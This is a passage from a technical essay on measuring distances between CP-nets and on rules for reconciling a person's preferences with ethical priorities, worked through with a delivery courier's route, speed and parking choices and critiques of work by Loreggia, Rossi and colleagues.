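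O-CPD is a true distance for a fixed order of features, because it compares complete rankings. Its errors come from pairs that at least one network leaves unranked, since extending the partial orders ranks them anyway. For the courier, it counts 24 disagreements, but only 16 pairs are in opposite order. Five of the extra eight are pairs that neither the courier's preferences nor the priorities rank. In one of these pairs, the options are to drive past the school at 50 and park legally, or to take the ring road at 50 and stop in the bus lane. O-CPD counts a disagreement here because the courier's preferences and the priorities differ about the road.

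O-CPD can also get the order of two distances wrong. Suppose one colleague differs from the courier only about the route, another agrees about the route but differs about both speed and parking, and neither colleague has conditional preferences. The exact distances are 0.375 and 0.625, so the first colleague is closer. O-CPD gives 0.571 and 0.429, which makes the second colleague closer. If two networks disagree about the first feature in the order and that feature has no parents, O-CPD is above one half even if they agree about everything else.

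### How accurate the approximations are

Loreggia and colleagues show that the number of incomparable pairs limits the error of O-CPD, but they describe the resulting bounds as very loose. A CP-net with ten features and no dependencies leaves about 89% of pairs unranked, so the bounds are nearly useless for a network like the courier's. They therefore tested the approximations experimentally, using random networks because they had no real ones. They generated 1,000 networks of each size from two to nine features and set p to 0.5.

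With nine features, computing the exact distance took about 33 seconds for each pair of networks, while either approximation took 27 milliseconds. For very small networks the exact calculation was faster, because the approximations require matching the parents, which takes some time.

To test accuracy, they took three networks at a time and checked whether each approximation agreed with the exact distance on which of two was closer to the third. O-CPD gave the wrong answer about 9% of the time and I-CPD about 13%, and neither got noticeably worse as the networks grew. Two simple baselines, which compare lists of rows without weighting the rows by their effect on the ranking, did significantly worse. I-CPD also beat the baselines on networks that were not O-legal, where O-CPD doesn't apply.

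The paper also reports that the average error is never more than 10%. However, its printed formula adds signed percentage errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. A method that was 30% too high half the time and 30% too low the other half would have an average error of zero. This figure is therefore useful for judging bias but not very useful for judging the size of a typical error, for which the 9% and 13% are better evidence.

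It isn't clear how well these results carry over to real people's networks. There are many more ways to fill a large table than a small one, so a uniform random sample contains mostly networks with many arrows. Of the 488 acyclic networks with three yes/no features, only 8 have no arrow, like the courier's preferences, and 48 have one, like the priorities. The other 432 have two or three. Arrows generally reduce the number of incomparable pairs, which cause the errors in O-CPD, so the approximations may be less accurate for people with simple preferences than in the experiments.

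### Training a neural network to estimate the distance

In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) train a neural network to estimate the exact distance between the two CP-nets without constructing their induced orders. The network is *Siamese*, meaning that it passes its two inputs through encoders of the same design. Each encoder receives one matrix for a CP-net's graph and another for its tables, and compresses them into a short list of numbers. Further layers use the two lists to estimate the distance. In some versions, they first train the encoders as part of an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it.

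They used random networks with three to seven features, 900 for training and 100 for testing at each size, and trained the estimator on all pairs of training networks. The three-feature set was smaller because only 488 such networks are possible. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, a companion paper by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, tested the task they consider more useful, deciding which of two networks is closer to a reference. The figures here are for the version of CPMetric that uses one autoencoder for both the graph and the tables.

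| Features | Average error, CPMetric | Average error, I-CPD | Right about which is closer, CPMetric | Right about which is closer, I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 85.1% | 89.9% |

These averages ignore the sign of the errors, so they don't have the problem described above. CPMetric is clearly better at estimating the distance, and at seven features it takes about 0.14 milliseconds, compared with 4.65 for I-CPD. But it is worse at deciding which of two networks is closer. Loreggia and colleagues suggest that this is related to the direction of the errors. If a method overestimates both distances by a similar amount, it still puts them in the right order, whereas small errors in random directions can reverse the order of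 two similar distances.

The advantage in speed is also smaller than it looks, because CPMetric must be trained on exact distances. At 33 seconds each, computing the distances for all 404,550 pairs of 900 networks with nine features would take one machine about five months. Loreggia and colleagues hope that encoders trained on small networks will help with larger ones, but leave this to future work. So far, CPMetric has been shown to work only on networks small enough for the exact distance to be computed, and I-CPD takes a few milliseconds on networks of that size.

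CPMetric has a further drawback that matters more for ethical priorities. It produces only a number, so the courier cannot see which row to dispute. With O-CPD or I-CPD, anyone can see how much each row contributed to the total.

### Constraints and rankings of importance

Some outcomes may be impossible, and disagreements about them presumably matter less. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub) compares CP-nets with constraints. It defines similarity as the share of swaps that both networks rank the same way, although the 0.167 reported in its worked example is the share they rank differently. The method requires both networks to have the same graph and the same constraints.

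If we add the redundant arrow to the courier's preferences so that the graphs match, the courier's preferences and the priorities differ on 10 of 12 swaps, or 0.833. This fraction is close to the exact distance of 0.804 and is very easy to calculate. It is also a true distance, and it resembles the count that Ali and colleagues use for merging networks. It may be a better choice than I-CPD for comparing preferences with priorities, although it ignores every pair that differs in more than one feature.

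The constraints do not affect the result, however. If roadworks close the school street, four outcomes remain. The courier's preferences match the priorities on speed on the ring road but not on parking, so they differ on half of the swaps that are still possible. The formula still gives 0.833 because it also counts the impossible outcomes. Alkhiri and Mouhoub also suggest comparing only the best feasible outcomes, by counting the features on which they differ. With the school street closed, the count would be one, because only Parking differs. This takes more computation, since it requires finding those outcomes first, but the result is more useful in practice.

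*Lexicographic preference trees* have no incomparable pairs of outcomes. Each tree puts the features in order of importance, and the most important feature on which two outcomes differ determines which is better. Li and Kazimipour's *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* gives a way to calculate the exact Kendall tau distance between two such trees without listing any pairs of outcomes. For each combination of a node from one tree and a node from the other, the algorithm computes how many pairs of outcomes the two nodes order in opposite ways. The nodes may concern the same feature but rank its values differently, or they may concern different features because the trees differ on which is more important.

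O-CPD is in effect the distance between two such trees with the same order of importance. Li and Kazimipour's method also allows the orders to differ. Suppose the courier considers Speed most important, then Route, then Parking, while the priorities put Route first. The distance is then 20/28 = 0.714, compared with 0.857 when both put Route first. However, this format requires everyone to say which features matter most, and the priorities must rank every pair of outcomes.

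### Using distance to justify a vote

Loreggia and colleagues also use O-CPD to defend sequential voting, in which a group decides one feature at a time. Their argument uses *distance rationalizability*, a standard way of justifying a voting rule. Suppose we change the voters' CP-nets until they show some agreed kind of consensus, keeping the sum of the distances between the old and new networks as small as possible. If the winner under that consensus is always the winner under the rule, the rule selects the outcome the voters are closest to agreeing on.

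They claim this for three kinds of consensus. They are right about the strongest, in which everyone has the same network. The total distance is a sum over rows, so the common network with the smallest total distance follows the majority in every row, and sequential voting follows the same majorities.

In the second kind, people need only share a favourite outcome, and the claim fails. Suppose eleven people vote on Route and then Speed. Six prefer the ring road and five the school street. On the ring road, six prefer 50 and five prefer 30, while on the school street all eleven prefer 30. Sequential voting selects the ring road at 50. With two features, changing someone's Route row adds 4 to the distance and changing one Speed row adds 1. To make the ring road at 50 everyone's favourite, five people must change their Route row and five must change their Speed row for the ring road, a total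 distance of 25. To make the school street at 30 everyone's favourite, six people must change only their Route row, a total distance of 24. The nearest consensus therefore selects the school street at 30 instead of the ring road at 50.

The third kind requires only that more than half of the voters share a favourite. Loreggia and colleagues argue that the original votes are then already the nearest consensus. Their argument doesn't cover cases like the one in the previous section, where three voters had three different favourites and sequential voting selected a fourth outcome. Sequential voting may still be a sensible way to settle a community's priorities, but only the first of these justifications supports it.

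### Whether the number means anything ethically

A normalized distance of 0.804 suggests that the courier's preferences are far from what ethics and law require, but how seriously to take this figure depends on several choices unrelated to ethics.

O-CPD depends partly on the order of the features. Route has to come before Speed, but Parking can go anywhere. If Parking comes before Speed, O-CPD rises from 0.857 to 26/28 = 0.929, although neither network has changed.

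The distance also depends on which features the modeller includes. Suppose the modeller adds the van's radio, and both networks rank having it on for traffic news above having it off. The courier is no more or less ethical than before, but the exact distance falls from 0.804 to 0.597 because the networks now agree on more comparisons. O-CPD falls to 0.8 if the radio comes last in the order and to 0.4 if it comes first. A company could therefore make its vans look more ethical by adding a few harmless features to the model.

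The most serious objection is that the distance gives equal weight to every pair of outcomes that the two networks rank in opposite order, however grave or trivial the difference between the outcomes. Two other couriers might each depart from the priority network in one row, the first by preferring to pass the school at 50 rather than 30, and the second by preferring to stop in the bus lane rather than use a bay.

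| Courier's only departure | Exact distance | O-CPD | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ≻ 30 on the school street | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| door ≻ bay | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.250 |

The exact distance from the priorities is almost twice as large for preferring to park illegally as for preferring to speed past a school. This is because the row about speed has a condition, so it directly ranks only the two swaps on the school street, whereas the row about parking ranks four. Each further yes/no condition on a rule halves the number of swaps it ranks directly. If the speed rule applied only while children were crossing, breaking it would count for even less compared with illegal parking. A rule's weight therefore depends on how precisely somebody has described the circumstances, and duties that apply only after a breach will usually have little weight because they always have at least one condition.

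This result has some merit. The first courier's favourite plan is the ring road at 50 with legal parking, exactly as the priorities recommend, so the taste for speeding matters only when an address is on the school street. The second courier would park illegally on every delivery. But the distance reflects neither how often situations arise nor how serious they are. If nearly all the parcels were for the school street, the first courier would endanger children every day, and the distance would still be 0.196.

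A modeller could weight each row's contribution by how grave the breach is and how often it would happen. O-CPD is already a weighted sum of rows, so the calculation would be easy, but the weights would bring back the invented penalties of weighted constraints, which CP-nets avoid. *Ethics2vec* makes the more general point that most ethical considerations involve values people can't measure or compare, such as a human life and the cost of a treatment. Any measure of alignment therefore first needs a common space for them. The Kendall tau distance creates one by giving every pair of outcomes the same weight. This is a substantive ethical assumption, and I doubt many people would accept it if asked directly.

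Some weaker uses of the distance don't depend on this assumption. A distance of zero means the preferences match the priorities completely. If one courier departs from the priorities in some rows, and another departs in those same rows and others too, O-CPD with a fixed order of features puts the second further away, whatever weights one would choose. The row-by-row contributions also show where a conflict comes from. Of the 24 disagreements O-CPD counts for the courier, 16 come from the Route row, so a dispatcher who wanted to bring the van's plans closer to the priorities would know to start there.

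## Choosing an outcome when the two networks disagree

A distance of 0.804 shows that the courier's preferences conflict with the priorities, but the courier still has to deliver the parcel. The courier's favourite plan, the school street at 50 with parking at the door, ranks last under the priorities, which favour the ring road at 50 with the legal bay. To choose a plan, a system can allow small departures from the priorities, put the priorities before the preferences throughout, or rule out illegal plans and rank the rest.

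### Two thresholds

Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable proposed a rule of the tolerant kind in 2018. As Rossi and Mattei describe it, people may follow their own preferences if these are close enough to the ethical principles. If they aren't, the system suggests or enforces a compromise. cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, a set of student notes on a lecture that Loreggia gave in 2021, sets out the steps:

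1. Measure the distance between the two networks. If it is within a threshold t₁, take the outcome that the preferences rank first.
2. Otherwise, find the best outcome in the priority network, which the notes call the "optimal ethical decision".
3. Move down the preference order until an outcome is closer to that decision than a second threshold, t₂.

The threshold t₂ applies to outcomes rather than networks, so it needs its own measure. The simplest is the number of features on which two outcomes differ, which Alkhiri and Mouhoub also use to compare favourites. Suppose t₁ is 0.3. The distance between the courier's two networks is well above that, so the courier has to search for a compromise. The table shows the outcome at which the search stops for each limit on how many features may differ from the ring road at 50 with the bay.

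| Features that may differ | Plan the courier may take | Law broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ring road, 50, bay | none |
| 1 | school street, 50, bay | speed limit |
| | ring road, 50, door | parking rule |
| 2 or 3 | school street, 50, door | both |

Any tolerance above zero lets the courier break the law. The obvious lawful compromise is to take the school street at 30 and use the bay, which gives the courier the preferred road. The procedure never selects this plan because it differs from the ethical optimum in two features, and once two features may differ, the courier can keep the favourite plan.

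With a tolerance of one, which law the courier breaks depends on how the program orders the plans, because the preference network leaves the two acceptable ones incomparable. If the program sorts by route before parking, it first reaches the plan that takes the school street at 50 and uses the bay, so the van speeds past the school. If it sorts by parking before route, it first reaches the plan that takes the ring road at 50 and parks at the door, so the van blocks the bus lane. A programmer could make this choice without giving it any thought.

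Measuring t₂ by the priority network's ranking would help. Alkhiri and Mouhoub mention counting worsening flips, and the safest count is the length of the longest chain. By that measure, the ring road at 50 with the door is one flip below the ethical optimum, while the school street at 50 with the bay is three flips below. A tolerance of one then excludes the speeding, though it still permits the parking offence.

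The purpose of t₁ is less clear. Without it, the system would compare everyone's favourite plan with the ethical optimum, and anyone whose favourite was close enough would keep it. So t₁ matters only for people whose networks are close to the priorities but whose favourite plan is too far from the ethical optimum, and it lets them keep that plan. It saves little computation, since finding both favourites takes two sweeps. Perhaps the best defence of t₁ is that people with generally sound preferences deserve some latitude. But the courier from the previous section who departs from the priorities only by preferring 50 past the school has a distance of 0.196. With t₁ at 0.3, this courier may drive at 50 whenever a parcel is for the school street.

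The threshold is also easy to get around. Adding the van's radio to both networks lowered the original courier's distance from 0.804 to 0.597. If t₁ were 0.7, this change would remove the restrictions on the courier.

Rossi and Loreggia say the procedure produces a decision that complies with the ethical principles and is close enough to the person's preferences. However, the steps above guarantee only that the decision is close to what the principles recommend. The difference matters little when choosing a restaurant, but "close to legal" is an odd standard for road traffic, because a decision can meet it and still break the law.

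### What the preferences lose

The group's experiments examined whether ethical limits would leave people with decisions they dislike. Loreggia and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off in which decision quality, judged by the person's own preferences, "does not significantly degrade".

How far this holds for other people must depend on how much their favourite differs from the ethical optimum. If researchers draw both networks at random, as this group did to test its distances, the two favourites agree on half the features on average. With ten yes/no features and a tolerance of two, the decision has to differ from the person's favourite on an average of about three features. For someone whose favourite differs from the ethical optimum on all ten, it has to differ on at least eight.

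The courier's loss from full compliance, which means taking the ring road at 50 and using the bay, is fairly large. The courier prefers three of the other seven plans to this one, prefers this one to a fourth, and can't compare it with the remaining three. Real conflicts between preferences and norms are presumably more like this than like a random draw, because laws tend to exist where many people would otherwise do something else.

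### Giving the priorities precedence

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* states that ethics should override preferences when the two conflict. This principle is hard to reconcile with any t₂ that lets the courier speed past a school. Rossi's suggested merger of the two CP-nets is stricter, because it counts preferences only when they are consistent with the moral order.

The system can choose in two stages. It first finds the available outcomes that no other available outcome dominates in the priority network. If several remain, it uses the preference network to choose among them.

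For the courier, the result is the ring road at 50 with the bay, whatever the preferences are. An acyclic priority network with complete tables always has a single best outcome, so preferences can matter only when that outcome is unavailable. A modeller who wants people to have some choice therefore has to leave gaps or ties in the tables. If the priority network does not rank the ring-road speeds, two outcomes remain after the first stage, the ring road with the bay at either 50 or 30. The courier chooses 50, while a courier who wanted to save fuel would choose 30.

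A simpler version of strict priority compares outcomes in pairs, using the priority network wherever it ranks a pair and the preferences wherever it doesn't. This can go round in circles. Imagine another courier who prefers the school street, and on that street would rather drive at 30 and use the bay, but on the ring road likes to drive at 50 and stop at the door. The comparisons include these three:

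- The priorities rank the ring road at 30 with the bay above the school street at 30 with the bay.
- The preferences rank the school street at 30 with the bay above the ring road at 50 with the door.
- The preferences rank the ring road at 50 with the door above the ring road at 30 with the bay.

The priority network leaves the last two pairs unranked, so the preferences determine their order, and each of the three plans loses to one of the others. This cycle doesn't prevent a winner while the ring road at 50 with the bay is available, because that plan beats every other. If it isn't available, the pairwise version may have no winner, but the two-stage version always has at least one candidate.

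Gaps in the priority network can also let in options that nobody meant to allow. Suppose the network does not rank speeds on the ring road, and the ring road then gets a minimum speed of 40, which rules out driving there at 30. The ring road at 30 was the only option ranked above the school street at 30, so the school street at 30 with the bay now survives the first stage alongside the ring road at 50 with the bay. A courier who cared enough about the route would take the school street, even though the network ranks the ring road above it and the ring road is open.

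### Treating the law as a limit

Under both rules so far, a legal duty is one more row in a ranking. A modeller can instead turn the legal rows into hard constraints and use CP-nets only to compare the outcomes the law permits. To do this, the modeller needs a separate record of which rows express legal duties.

A *constrained CP-net* is a CP-net with constraints on which values can occur together. Its solutions are the feasible outcomes that no other feasible outcome dominates. There may be more than one, even if the CP-net alone has a single best outcome. Alkhiri and Mouhoub give the example of Anila, whose favourite meal is beef with salad and red wine. If the restaurant serves beef only with white wine and chicken only with red, she can't have it. The two undominated meals are then beef with salad and white wine, and chicken with salad and red wine.

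In the courier's case, the constraints exclude driving at 50 on the school street and stopping at the door. A program can search for solutions with the usual sweep, backtracking whenever it breaks a constraint. It starts with Route and chooses the school street. It then tries 50, which is illegal there, and changes to 30. Next it tries the door, which is also illegal, and changes to the bay. The first feasible outcome is therefore the school street at 30 with the bay. This outcome must be undominated because the search visits outcomes in an order that agrees with the preference network.

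To find any other solutions, the program compares each new feasible outcome with those it has kept. The ring road at 50 with the bay is incomparable with the school street at 30 with the bay, so the program keeps both. The ring road at 30 with the bay is worse than both, so the program drops it. The program then uses the ethical ranking to choose between the two remaining plans, and selects the ring road at 50 with the bay.

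In this arrangement ethics only breaks ties. If the courier added that Route matters more than Speed, the preferences alone would rank the school street at 30 above the ring road at 50, and the ethical row about the school street would not be used. Some people would welcome this because they think a courier who obeys the law may decide the rest by personal preference. Others would apply the ethical ranking before the preferences, so that the courier decides only what law and ethics both leave open.

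Finding the solutions of a constrained CP-net is NP-hard, and the dominance checks can also be slow. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* offers two ways to avoid those checks. One adds the relative importance of features to the CP-net, which guarantees a single best outcome if the network is consistent. The other replaces the CP-net with a lexicographic preference tree, and its search can stop at the first feasible outcome because it is better than all the others. Both methods require an order of importance, which can change the outcome. The courier goes past the school at 30 if Route is most important, but takes the ring road at 50 if Speed is.

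If some ethical considerations come in degrees, a modeller may want both hard and soft constraints. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2009) proposed a framework that handles hard constraints, soft constraints and conditional preferences together, because many real optimization problems contain all three. The speed limit could then be a hard constraint, danger to children could be a soft constraint with several levels, and a CP-net could represent the courier's tastes.

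### When the best plan is not available

In the basic example, strict priority and the legal limit give the same answer. They give different answers when some plans are impossible, which often happens in practice. The table compares the rules in four situations, with a tolerance of one feature for the two-threshold procedure. In the second situation, a van can reach the ring road's only bay from the slow lane but not at 50, so no plan can combine the ring road, a speed of 50 and the bay.

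| Situation | Two thresholds | Strict priority | Law as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight plans possible | school 50 bay, or ring 50 door | ring 50 bay | ring 50 bay |
| Ring-road bay reachable only at 30 | depends on the reference | ring 50 door | school 30 bay |
| Parcel for the school street | school 50 bay, or school 30 door | school 30 bay | school 30 bay |
| Same, with the bay closed | school 50 door | school 30 door | no plan |

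The slow-lane case is awkward for all three. The priority network now has two undominated plans, the ring road at 30 with the bay and the ring road at 50 with the door. Strict priority uses the courier's preferences to decide between them, and the courier prefers the door. The van therefore stops in the bus lane, although a lawful plan on the ring road exists. The priorities leave the two plans unranked only because nobody weighed a parking offence against holding up traffic, but under strict priority either plan is permissible.

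If the law is used as a limit, the van obeys every law but takes the school street, because the courier prefers it to the ring road when the speed is 30 on both. The ethical ranking does not affect the choice.

The two-threshold procedure needs a single ethical optimum, but here there are two candidates. If we use the ring road at 50 with the door, the courier's favourite plan differs from it only in the route, so the courier is allowed to speed past the school and stop in the bus lane. If we use the ring road at 30 with the bay, the search ends with either the school street at 30 with the bay or the ring road at 30 with the door.

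A better order for this courier would be law first, then ethics, then preferences. It selects the ring road at 30 with the bay in the slow-lane case and agrees with the legal limit in the other three. Like the legal limit, it leaves nothing to choose from when every plan breaks some law, as with the closed bay. The system then has to fall back on the full priority ranking, which selects 30, or refer the decision to a person. Referring it may often be right, since a dispatcher could choose something outside the eight plans, such as holding the parcel until the bay reopens.

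### Cost, explanation and the choice of thresholds

Strict priority requires the least computation of the rules when every plan is possible, because a single sweep through the priority network finds the best outcome. If some combinations of values are impossible, finding that outcome becomes a constrained optimization problem, which is in general as hard as applying the legal limit.

A program running the two-threshold procedure can approximate the distance between the networks in polynomial time with the methods of Loreggia and colleagues, but its search for an outcome can be slow if it moves down the preference order one outcome at a time. If there are 20 yes/no features, the person disagrees with the priorities on all of them, and the tolerance is one, the program might reject more than a million outcomes before it reached an acceptable one. It would do better to pick the person's favorite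 among the 21 outcomes within one feature of the ethical optimum.

Under strict priority, a system can explain a refusal by citing the chain of rows that ranks the ring road above the school street and the bay above the door. Under the legal limit, it can name the law that each preferred plan would break. Both explanations give the courier something definite to dispute. The two-threshold procedure adds two numbers to the explanation, and a courier who wants to know why the limit is 0.3 rather than 0.4 must ask whoever chose it.

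Choosing the thresholds is a moral decision, since raising t₂ from one feature to two permits the worst plan in the priority network. Rossi and Mattei envisage a "contextual approach" to the relative weight of preferences and ethics, which presumably means stricter thresholds for driving than for choosing a film, but somebody still has to set them for each context. In *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues propose measuring distance from the ethical principles of the agent's community. This narrows down whose priorities count but doesn't settle who may depart from them, or how far. In the lecture slides *AI Ethics* (2019), Rossi calls the origin of values and ethical constraints the "elephant in the room" and recommends consulting many stakeholders. Such a consultation should cover the thresholds as much as the tables.

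Loreggia and colleagues also consider a test without thresholds. They represent a course of action as a third CP-net and check whether it is closer to the person's preferences or to the ethical priorities. This avoids having to choose thresholds, but the standard then depends on the person. The further someone's preferences are from the priorities, the worse a course of action can be and still count as closer to the priorities.

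### Constraints learned from examples

All these rules assume that somebody has written the priorities down. Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose work Rossi and Mattei discuss alongside the CP-net approach, have the system learn them from examples. They use the *contextual bandit*, a standard model of repeated choice. At each step, the system sees a description of the situation, such as a viewer's profile, chooses an action, such as a film to recommend, and receives a reward based on how well the choice went. Over time it learns which actions earn high rewards in which situations.

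In this work, a teacher also supplies examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour before the system starts running. For example, a parent setting up a child's account marks films that the child may or may not watch. The system learns one policy from these examples and another from the rewards, so it can avoid an unsuitable film even if children would love it. The designer can use a parameter to set the system anywhere between following only the learned constraints and following only the rewards.

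This parameter works much like t₂ and raises similar problems. Suppose it worked as a weighted average, with the earlier numbers from the courier's story. The courier values a plan by adding 5 points for the school street, 3 for driving at 50 and 4 for the door. The penalties are those of the weighted constraints, from 0 to 14. The best plan changes with w, the weight on the penalties, as follows.

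| Weight on the penalties | Best plan |
|---|---|
| below 0.3 | school street, 50, door |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | school street, 30, door |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | ring road, 50, door |
| above 0.5 | ring road, 50, bay |

The van stops in the bus lane unless the penalties count for at least as much as the preferences. The lawful drive past the school with legal parking is never the top choice here either. With a learned system, nobody has written down the penalties, so an observer would see only that the van's behaviour changed when the designer changed the parameter.

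Rossi and Loreggia point out that learned systems are hard to explain and may not follow norms that are missing from the data, while symbolic methods such as CP-nets scale badly and are less flexible. Learning suits the parent's case, since it is easier for a parent to mark twenty films than to define what makes a film unsuitable. A speed limit doesn't need examples because the rule is already stated in words, and a system that learned it from observed driving might learn to exceed it slightly.

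Rossi's 2019 slides outline a way to combine CP-nets with faster trained models. CP-nets would handle decisions at first, and their answers would be used to train models of the person's preferences, the ethical constraints and the comparison between them. A model would take over once it had been trained on enough cases, but CP-nets would still handle any decision where its confidence was too low. The slides list the full system as future work. The models would also learn any flaws in the rule used to train them, so that rule needs to be chosen first.

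### Where ethics enters a group decision

When several people decide together, someone also has to choose where ethics enters the process. Rossi raises this question in her slides. Her diagram of a moral group decision includes an ethical ordering for each agent, shared principles, and an ethical ordering for society. Ethics could shape each person's ballot, count as an extra voter, or filter the options.

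The priority network can be added as an extra voter, the "dummy agent" that Greene and colleagues wondered about. If three couriers with the preferences used throughout share one van and vote feature by feature, this fourth voter loses three to one on each of Route, Speed and Parking. The group therefore chooses the plan ranked worst in the priority network. Giving the extra voter enough votes to win every time would amount to strict priority and make the vote unnecessary.

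Putting ethics into each ballot seems more respectful of the voters, and it works if everyone applies the same complete priorities. If people only make sure that their own favourite is lawful, the group can still break the law. Suppose a city bans stopping in the bus lane on the school street during school hours, and three couriers have these favourites:

| Courier | Route | Time | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
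| A | school street | school hours | bay |
| B | school street | later | door |
| C | ring road | school hours | door |
| Majority | school street | school hours | door |

Each favourite is lawful, but the majority on every feature gives the combination that the city bans. If an odd number of people vote on independent yes/no features, this can't happen with a ban on a single value or a pair of values, because any two majorities share a voter, whose own favourite would break the ban. It can happen only when a ban combines three or more conditions, which is common in law. Rossi and Mattei hope for ethical guarantees that carry over from the parts of a system to the whole, and warn that combining many AI systems is risky without them. In this example, lawfulness doesn't carry over from the three favourites to the outcome of an ordinary majority vote.

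A filter prevents this if it is applied before or during the vote. A feature-by-feature vote produces only one plan, so if a filter applied afterwards rejects that plan, there is no runner-up to replace it. Applying the law during the vote always produces a lawful plan if one exists, but whoever sets the order of the features can then influence which plan wins. For example, if the three couriers who share a van vote on Route first, they choose the school street, and the law then requires a speed of 30 and the bay. If they vote on Speed first, they choose 50 and then have to take the ring road and use the bay.

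*On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* instead aims to keep some agreement among all stakeholders when their statements conflict, even if what remains isn't enough to make a decision. For the courier's two networks, only the shared preference for 50 on the ring road remains, and that doesn't settle whether the van should be there.

Rossi also proposes that under any such method, the group's choice should become more moral if one person moves to a more moral ordering. This requirement is attractive, but whether a method meets it depends on what "more moral" means. Suppose three people vote on Route and then Speed, and all want a Speed of 30 on the school street.

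| Voter | Preferred road | Preferred speed on the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| X | ring road | 50 |
| Y | ring road | 30 |
| Z | school street | 50 |

The group chooses the ring road at 50, the best option in the priority network. Z then comes to prefer the ring road but would drive there at 30. Z's approximate distance from the priorities, measured by O-CPD, falls from 0.667 to 0.167, because the route counts for more than the speed on one road. Yet the group now chooses the ring road at 30, which ranks lower in the priority network. The condition fails because one of Z's rows moved closer to the priorities while another moved away, and the vote on speed depended on the row that moved away. The problem would not arise in this case if people counted as more moral only when none of their rows moved away from the priorities.
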